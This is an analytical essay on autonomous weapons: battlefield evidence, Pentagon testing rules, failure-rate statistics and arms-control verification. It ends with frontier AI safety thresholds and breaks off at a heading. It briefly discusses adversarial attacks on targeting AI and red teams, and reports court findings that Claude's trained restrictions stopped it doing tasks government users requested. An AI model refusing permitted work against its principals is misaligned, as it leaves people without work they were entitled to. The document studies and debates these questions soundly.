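Weapons that use machine learning are worth treating separately because they can fail in new ways. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told The Verge that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in their backpack, so a munition that searches for radars will ignore them. An image-recognition system might mistake the same child for a soldier. But simple sensors don't make a weapon safe. An anti-personnel mine has no machine learning, and it can't tell a child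 from a soldier. The 2025 criteria cover weapons that fail in new ways, which are not necessarily the ones that kill the most civilians.

The criteria also cover systems that only give advice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include these because advice can shape a decision to kill. But they call any system that meets the criteria an "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon system", even if a person approves every strike, so a reader told that such weapons are already in use still needs to know whether a person chose the targets.

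### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, which had attacked Tripoli in 2019. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. The panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

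The press noticed this passage in May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quoted Kallenborn, who wrote that such an event would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". Axios also said it wasn't clear whether the attack had killed anyone, though it thought the panel implied it probably had.

The panel's wording, which Rešlová reprints, supports less than the headlines suggested. The panel wrote that drones *or* autonomous weapons had engaged the convoys, so it did not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It said the weapons did not require a data link, but an operator may still have been using one. Vincent takes the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's forces, but the phrase directly follows a reference to the Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to describe losses among those.

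Specialists disagreed about what to infer from the report. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

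McDonald's reading fits the text better. The Libyan case is good evidence that a weapon whose maker said it could attack people by itself was on a battlefield in 2020, but weak evidence that it did so. Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control, so even better eyewitnesses could not have told which mode it was in. Only the drone's records or its operators could show that.

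### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack

The evidence from Ukraine is more direct, because soldiers there have described how their drones work. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian report from August 2026, relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses the lessons of the fighting for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said many Ukrainian drones have a function called "target lock".

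Once the operator has marked a target on the video feed, the software tracks it and corrects the drone's course, even if Russian jamming cuts the link. A steep dive can also cut the link on the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone that connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal.

Target lock doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon, but it lets an attack continue after the link is lost and the operator can no longer call it off, even if a bus pulls up beside a truck marked as the target. An artillery shell can't be called back after firing either, but a drone can also lose track of its target and follow another vehicle.

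In June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in trucks and attacked the aircraft there, hitting 41 by its own count. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the routes. Whether those drones count as autonomous weapons depends on whether people had also chosen the individual aircraft, which Ukraine did not make clear in its statement.

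Zhluktenko said all the systems then on the battlefield had a human in the loop "to a significant extent". In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, published the following month, another Ukrainian specialist described less human control. He expected operators to remain necessary, but said an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and the drone then finds and identifies the target independently. If the operator knows only that there are probably fuel trucks in the area, the drone chooses which one to hit, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The article also includes the claim that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian drone units make public.

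The boldest claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, whose account to *New Scientist* is relayed in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026). He said that in a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no control link or video. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said of such a drone. Operators later sent other drones to look, and he reported that the ten had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

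If this is accurate, autonomous weapons have killed people whom no human chose as targets, as the 2015 signatories feared. But the claim comes from one man in the Ukrainian defence industry, which benefits from a reputation for advanced technology. Nobody saw the attack as it happened, and a later inspection could easily miss other victims or count damage from an earlier strike.

UNITED24 Media adds that the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. The rules show what the ministry intends, but they don't establish what each unit does when operators lose their link to a weapon.

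### Russian drones over Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight. The Ukrainian air force counted 29 jet-powered drones heading for the capital in five hours, according to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). Most resembled the Geran-5, which flies more like a cruise missile than a quadcopter. The attacks killed eight people and injured 47.

That day Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on electronic warfare known as "Flash", said that Russia was now hitting Kyiv mainly with drones that guide themselves. He explained in UA.News' *Kyiv is being shelled indiscriminately using the Shahed autonomous guidance system* that Ukraine jams both satellite navigation and radio control around the city, so the drones have to operate without either. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, a Romanian report, also cites him as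 saying that when jamming prevents some drones from identifying their target, they keep searching until they run out of fuel. Others, he said, may strike without identifying anything precisely.

"Autonomous guidance" covers two different abilities. A drone may compare the ground below with stored pictures to find its way to coordinates that a planner chose. Cruise missiles do much the same, and the 2015 signatories did not count them as autonomous weapons. A drone that reaches a city and then searches for something to hit is an autonomous weapon in the functional sense. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator.

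Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, also says that Russia is using drones with AI against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), he told the BBC that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. He expects Russia to build more of these drones in 2027 and to add AI to cheap cruise missiles.

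These accounts come from officials and journalists on one side of the war and from one outside analyst. None of them identifies a drone that chose its own target on 2 December, so nobody can say whether such a drone killed any of the eight. Some of the damage came from drones that crashed in the city after Ukraine shot them down. If investigators recovered an intact flight computer, they might at least establish whether its software could select a target.

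If Beskrestnov is right, Russia has departed from the restrained practice that the ICRC describes, because a drone that searches a capital city until its fuel runs out operates among civilians and beyond a supervisor's reach. Kryzhanivska also reports that analysts warn that Russia flies its drones in daylight, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. This would mean that Russia is testing a weapon on a city while still developing it.

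### Software that recommends targets in Gaza

The best-known AI systems used in Gaza are not weapons. Lavender, for example, is software that the Israeli military has used to recommend people as targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as deployed, among command systems that help with targeting and summarising reports. It is a decision aid because a person has to accept the recommendation and order a strike with a separate weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons that used the functional definition would not cover it.

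How much protection this offers depends on what the person knows and how long they have to decide. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that "human-in-the-loop" was coming to mean somebody pressing a "go" button with little insight into what the system is doing or why. Their 2025 paper adds that people often defer to faulty recommendations, particularly when they are under time pressure or unsure whether they have the authority to intervene. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in this position.

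Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, and that an operator who disagrees with it and turns out to be right changes nothing. He goes too far, because an operator who correctly rejects a target saves that person's life. But he has a point about the pressure to defer, because a strike that doesn't happen leaves no evidence that the operator was right, while an operator who wrongly lets an enemy go may have to explain it.

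To judge how well human approval worked as a check on Lavender's recommendations in Gaza, investigators would need to know how often officers rejected a recommendation and how long they spent on each one. A low rejection rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them, so investigators would also have to compare a sample of the approved targets with what was later found to be true about those people.

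### Drones in Sudan

In a report carried by KPBS, the American broadcaster NPR cites a UN claim that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, and says humans remain in control for now, "albeit very remotely".

The figure is a share, so it doesn't measure how many people died, and it would rise if other kinds of killing became rarer. It also covers every kind of drone. If a person picked the target each time, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would have prevented few of these deaths, and the law against targeting civilians already applied to all of them. Sudan is strong evidence that armed drones are a present danger to civilians, but weak evidence about autonomy. It still shows what forces that already have drones are willing to do with them.

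### Existence, scale and the choice of people

People who say that autonomous weapons are already here may mean that the technology exists, that armies use it on a large scale, or that it kills people whom nobody approved as targets. The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

The Harpy alone proves that the technology exists. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 newer systems from nine countries in a table based on public information from 2019 to 2024. They class 14 as deployed, including the Kargu, Russia's Lancet loitering munition, the Ukrainian Saker Scout quadcopter and an armed Estonian ground vehicle called THeMIS. The table is less useful for judging how independently these systems act, because it mixes weapons with planning software and has no column for whether a person approves the target.

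Fewer of the new weapons seem able to attack people by themselves. Besides the Kargu-2 and two models designed for cities, Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention at least 14 loitering munitions whose specifications suggest they can find and follow an individual person. But specifications are partly advertising, and makers and governments are often vague about what the software can do and whether anyone has used it without supervision.

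Armies use AI guidance on a large scale. The 2025 paper cites a count of more than 2,800 Lancets launched at Ukrainian artillery, and the Lancet reportedly has some ability to find targets autonomously. UNITED24 Media writes that interceptor drones now make nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills and succeed up to 95 percent of the time with help from AI. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the TFL-1, a module that fits several drone models and keeps following a target after the link is lost. But these numbers don't show how many attacks went ahead without a person choosing the target, and the interceptors destroy aircraft and drones rather than people on the ground.

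The main evidence that new autonomous weapons have killed people without anyone's approval is Kokhanovskyy's account of ten drones near Bakhmut. Libya is a possible case, and Kyiv may be another if Beskrestnov's description is correct. UNITED24 Media says the soldiers near Bakhmut were the first killed on a battlefield by fully autonomous weapons. That is true only if one doesn't count landmines, and perhaps the Patriot missile that killed the F/A-18's pilot in 2003. The number of recent cases may be higher than the public evidence suggests, because an autonomous attack looks like any other and the army responsible has little reason to announce it.

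Autonomous weapons are therefore a present danger, but the newest kind, which recognises people and kills them on its own, seems to have barely come into use.

### Taking the operator out

People still direct most current systems. Zhluktenko says this of Ukraine's drones, NPR says it of the drones that are killing civilians in three wars, and Ukraine's rules require it. One could therefore argue that there is still time to act before armies let machines choose whom to kill.

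Kallenborn replies that autonomy is "a matter of programming". An army that already owns drones with cameras, explosives and recognition software only has to let the software attack without waiting for approval. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may already switch between modes, with a person authorising the attack on one mission and the AI acting alone on another. American units made a similar switch in 1991, when they used the Patriot's automatic mode because of the threat from Scud missiles.

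Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a similar reason to switch. A drone that needs approval for each target is useless once it loses its link, unless its operator has already marked a target. According to UNIAN, Ukraine also sees autonomy as a way for its smaller army to resist Russia, by cutting the number of decisions each operator makes and perhaps letting one person run many drones at once. Human control can then disappear without anyone changing the software or breaking a rule, because an operator supervising 20 drones has only three seconds per target if each drone finds one in the same minute.

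But removing the operator is much easier than replacing the operator's judgement. The drones near Bakhmut supposedly attacked whatever they saw, which requires no ability to tell a soldier from a civilian. Lee's remark about errors suggests that the software can't yet make that distinction reliably. A small change to a program therefore produces the crude weapon that Anderson and Waxman expected somebody to build, not the discriminating one that Arkin hoped for.

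Armies have some reasons of their own to keep a human operator. The specialist who described area searches to UNN warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault and threaten friendly forces or civilians. That risk restrains an army fighting close to its own troops and towns much more than one flying drones over an enemy's city, where mistakes mostly harm the enemy's civilians.

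Russell's rule sets the time to start by counting back from the date the danger arrives. If a commander can bring that date forward to tomorrow by changing a setting, outsiders can't count on any warning. Tests of how often the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier therefore have to be finished while a person is still choosing the targets.

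## 2012 to 2026: testing military AI while it is being built

In the United States, the main rules for such tests are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, then a review every year. That update may change details, but the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), shows how the Pentagon meant to fit safety work into development.

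### Two approvals

The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does and doesn't ban any of them. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. It doesn't require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

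Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first decision and the head of purchasing for the second. They judge a design and a set of plans the first time, and evidence the second time:

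| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that operators and commanders can exercise it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and somebody is watching for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | There is a plan for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly |
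| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished their review |

Some autonomous weapons need only the Pentagon's ordinary approvals. The most important exemption is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they fire at objects rather than people and an operator can stop them. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would apparently qualify, although the 2003 shootdowns showed that a weapon aimed at objects can still kill people.

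Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are also exempt, which would cover Ukraine's "target lock". The operator must select an individual target or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. Selecting "any tank of this model" is too general, so a munition that searches for a type of target, as the Harpy does, needs both approvals.

Software that only suggests targets to a person doesn't need senior review either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, said that other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

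The first approval comes fairly late. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and according to Breaking Defense, Horowitz explained that the directive doesn't cover the laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments that come before. By the time of the first approval, engineers have usually chosen the sensors and the general design. If most decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage, as the study of military aviation mishaps found, many of them have already been made when senior officials first see the weapon. An earlier review would have less to examine, though, because nobody can write a detailed test plan for a design that changes every month.

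For years the Pentagon hardly used the senior review process. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The simplest explanation is that few weapons were far enough along in development to need review, since Breaking Defense described even the most advanced autonomous programmes as experimental in 2023. Other possible explanations are that managers avoided autonomous designs because they dreaded the review, or that their weapons were exempt.

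Human Rights Watch also objects that the deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need". This is a serious weakness, because armies have the strongest reasons to remove the operator during a war, when they can most easily claim an urgent need.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Weapons exempt from senior review still have to pass tests. The directive calls for verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification suits the user's purpose. Engineers test the weapon during development, and military users then test it in realistic conditions against an opponent who takes countermeasures.

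The directive calls on developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" but doesn't set a maximum failure rate. It states that acceptable doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

Suppose testers run a targeting system *n* times and it never picks the wrong target. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set that chance at 5 percent:

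$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. An army that used the system for 5,000 attacks might still hit nearly 50 wrong targets. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

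Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of trials. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003, or about one per 20,000 sorties. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less often than that, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a failure.

The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose 290 of the 300 trials took place in clear weather and ten in smoke. Alone, the ten smoke trials show only that the failure rate in smoke is below about 26 percent. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is only a rough guide when *n* is small.) A commander who has been told "below 1 percent" and uses the weapon in a burning town is relying on those ten trials.

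Trials may also be less independent than they look. If testers drive a vehicle past each of ten street scenes 30 times, and the software always makes the same choice at a given scene, the 300 runs provide little more information than ten runs would.

### Why learned software is harder to test

These limits apply to any weapon, but they matter more when software has learned its task from examples. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 article on military ethics, calls such systems brittle because they work badly outside the circumstances they were built for. An operator may not notice when a system has left those circumstances. Engineers can often calculate the speed at which a missile's fins will fail, but they have no comparable way to list every scene that will make a neural network fail. The article describes the range of scenarios to test as immense, "if not infinite".

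The directive encourages simulation, which makes it easier to run many trials. A computer might run 60,000 overnight, but they measure the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the simulated smoke scatters light differently from real smoke, more runs won't reveal the mistake. *Just preparation for war* favours data from real conditions when the risks are especially high.

Strictly speaking, a software update sets the number of clean trials back to zero, because the earlier trials tested different software. Engineers can often show which functions a change to hand-written code affects, but retraining a neural network can alter millions of internal numbers at once and may worsen a judgement that nobody meant to change.

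The directive requires retesting after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures can also require new approval from senior officials. But the directive also calls for systems that engineers can reprogram rapidly to correct mistakes. In a war these aims conflict. If the enemy introduces a new decoy on Monday, troops will want an update by Friday, and testers may need longer than that to check it.

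An average failure rate is also less meaningful when enemies look for failures to exploit. Suppose a paint pattern makes a system mistake a tank for an ambulance, and one vehicle in a million has that pattern by chance. Random trials will almost never find it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every tank. Testers therefore also need a "red team" to attack the system as an enemy would, though even a red team can't prove that it has found every weakness.

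The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on these problems. Its GARD programme developed defences against deceptive inputs and tools for testing those defences. A later programme, SABER, aims to build a red team for AI in battlefield systems. In a third programme, an AI pilot flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human-flown F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots aboard the AI-flown jet could take over. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

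The F-16 programme shows that engineers can change and test learned software quickly when a person is there to catch its mistakes, but it gives little evidence about how the software would behave without that person. Even if all 21 flights had been trials of the same software and none had failed, they would show only that it fails on fewer than about 13 percent of flights.

*Just preparation for war* recommends fielding autonomous weapons gradually. A military would at first let them do only low-risk tasks without supervision, then add more, as hospitals do with junior doctors. It might let a weapon attack warships on the open sea years before letting it attack vehicles in a town. Troops would get a useful weapon while testers collected data from real operations. This works only if commanders wait for the data before allowing the next task.

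### Faster purchases, fewer independent testers

The Pentagon has put more emphasis on speed since 2023. Replicator, its programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025, had delivered only hundreds by then, according to press reports. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere.

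Directive 3000.09 relies on that office to oversee standards for realistic tests, approve test plans for major programmes and judge whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. The cut weakened the main independent check on the armed services' test results, though it didn't halve the Pentagon's testing, because the services also test their own weapons.

By July 2026 Hegseth had ordered a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The manager will test a way of buying weapons that brings together operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises "rapid testing and fielding", according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous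 combat vehicles and long-range weapons by fiscal year 2028. An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Involving operators early could make the weapons safer, as Hawley argued after his work on the Patriot. The National Law Review describes a joint task force responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Its testers may find faults sooner because they work beside the users, but they will also belong to an organisation whose job is to get the weapons into service.

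Hegseth's memo of 28 September on counter-drone systems shows what faster approval involves. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main instructions:

- Lawyers should finish a weapons review within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
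- Officials will issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

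There is a good case for this. A base without defences is in danger every day that the paperwork continues, and repeating another service's tests takes time that testers could spend on something new. The danger is that different uses will be treated as the same. Even perfect results over an empty desert don't establish that an interceptor can ignore airliners near a city. The directive would also exempt many counter-drone weapons from senior review, because they defend bases against objects and an operator supervises them. The ordinary reviews that Hegseth wants to shorten are the main check on those weapons.

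Some 2026 policies would strengthen testing. Trump's June memorandum calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security and a dedicated test range, if Congress provides the money. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents and safety tests. Reporting to Congress would help, because outsiders can't judge whether testing is keeping up with development when armies keep the results secret.

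Rivalry between states can also lead them to test less. *Just preparation for war* warns that if one state boasts of a decisive advantage in AI, others may rush out weapons they haven't properly tested. It proposes that states publish how they test their weapons without revealing technical details. The Pentagon already does some of this by publishing Directive 3000.09, but that would reassure only rivals who believe the Pentagon follows it.

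The Pentagon expects to give AI a larger role in targeting. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts are consistent if the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing current ones.

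### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's plans also led to a dispute over who decides when AI is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

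After the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Hegseth and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denied.

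The Pentagon also argued that a model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, later wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

Two federal courts ruled differently. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

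On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, rather than for an American company that was open about its restrictions. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

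The courts ruled on the government's powers and motives, not on whether Claude could safely choose targets. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that a system wouldn't act when it should. Reducing one of these errors often increases the other, because a weapon that requires more certainty before firing will spare more civilians but also fail to attack more enemies. Testers could measure how often a particular weapon makes each error, but the press accounts include no such figures from either side.

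Anthropic's "not yet" suggests that better test results could change its position, whereas Michael's principle concerns who has the authority to decide and so does not depend on test results. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that a supplier's veto is unnecessary because its own directive requires two approvals and realistic tests for any fully autonomous weapon. That argument is weaker while the deputy secretary can waive the approvals and the independent test office has lost about half its staff.

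The dispute may also mean that the Pentagon learns less from its suppliers. The June memorandum says that no company should be able to disable or block an AI system that troops depend on, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The first demand is sensible, because no army wants a supplier to switch off its equipment during a war. But companies know a lot about how their models fail, and they may speak less freely about it if they think that voicing doubts will lose them contracts.

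### Research on checking a rival's weapons

The Pentagon can order tests of its own weapons but not of Russia's or China's, so an arms-control agreement needs some way for each side to check the other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who both work at an American national laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI researchers should take a leading part in finding one. They accept that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from AI, but they think the technical work shouldn't wait for the diplomats.

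Fujimoto and Benz take their model from nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and they write that the two looked identical from the outside. Experts developed equipment that told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Both sides could trust the result because it was a physical measurement that any trained specialist could repeat.

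Nothing comparable exists for AI. Even if a state handed over a weapon's code and trained network, inspectors couldn't work out from them everything the weapon might do. Researchers are developing methods to explain how neural networks work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to settle a dispute between rival experts. A state would also hesitate to share the code and network, because an enemy could study them for weaknesses.

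Fujimoto and Benz therefore propose research on what states could safely share, on safeguards that resist tampering, and on monitoring the computing power that armies use for AI. They suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. This may be true of large command systems, but it is less likely to be true of small weapons, because the software that lets a quadcopter recognise a person can run on a chip inside the drone, and a limit on large data centres wouldn't affect it.

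They also want rival governments to agree on how to communicate about AI failures before they deploy autonomous weapons. If a drone attacks the wrong country's ship, the drone's owner will need to convince the victim that it was an accident. Agreeing on this doesn't require either side to reveal its software, so it looks easier than verification.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that research may not be enough. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Many governments and companies can do biological research, and most of it has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI, and software is even easier to hide than a laboratory. Better measuring methods won't help if governments refuse inspections. But verification work involves many steps that must be done in order, so waiting to start until governments are willing would waste the opportunity.

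Another objection is that researchers can't check a weapon they have never seen. A method designed for a drone that doesn't exist yet could easily measure the wrong thing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that AI systems "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract" and that assessors must look at particular uses and settings. The nuclear precedent supports this, since the experts who built the neutron detector knew which two missiles they had to distinguish.

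AI Now thinks the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence shows that the systems are safe enough. Like Arkin's moratorium, this one would have to allow prototypes and trials to produce that evidence, so an army could still almost finish developing a weapon.

### What has to wait for a real system

Each argument is right about a different part of the work. Researchers can study verification before a weapon exists by using a similar system. For example, they could fit commercial drones with a tamper-resistant log that records whether a person approved each simulated attack, then ask a red team to forge it. If the red team succeeds, diplomats will know not to rely on the log. Even if it fails, the log will still need testing on real weapons, because their makers have more skill and stronger reasons to cheat.

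Officials can also decide early how often a weapon may fail, and how many trials it must pass in each kind of weather and terrain. It is better to do this before anybody has a product to defend, because an army that has paid for a weapon will be tempted to accept whatever failure rate it has. Officials can also set up the test range, train the red team and agree on how units will report incidents, since none of these steps depends much on the final design.

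Testers can't measure the failure rate until they have a prototype, because it depends on the particular camera, software and vehicle. They also need a prototype to study the crew's behaviour, because a crew can't learn to distrust a display before it exists. Every substantial redesign outdates some of these results, so testers have to work throughout development.

The directive requires monitoring because some faults will appear only after fielding. For monitoring to be useful, engineers need records from every mission, and commanders need the authority to withdraw the weapon until the engineers have corrected and retested it.

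## 2023 to 2026: general-purpose models that can serve as weapons

General-purpose AI models don't go through the Pentagon's reviews, because nobody develops them as weapons. But training that makes a model better at writing software also makes it better at finding flaws an attacker could exploit. AI companies have therefore based much of their safety work on what each model turns out to be able to do.

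### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer has said it will apply stated safeguards. The developer tests its models at intervals. When a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards must be working before the developer takes the next step, such as releasing it. The rule sets no date, so the safeguards are needed sooner if the technology advances faster.

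METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first frontier AI safety policies to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined them later, and twelve had published one by March 2025. The three policies in an earlier edition of the survey set conditions for halting development if the safeguards weren't good enough.

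OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. According to a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to test for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power behind its models doubled, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The interval matters because an ability can appear between two tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cited one ability that emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, and said a threefold increase or less might be enough to change how dangerous a model is.

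Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi argued that no team of testers will get as much out of a model as the whole internet will after release. A company should therefore set its threshold below the level of ability it fears.

As in Russell's rule, preparations have to fit into the time available, here the *W* months between the first warning and the day a model becomes dangerous. If safeguards take *L* months to build and *L* is greater than *W*, the developer has to hold the model back for *L* − *W* months or go ahead without adequate safeguards.

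### OpenAI's cyber levels, February to September 2026

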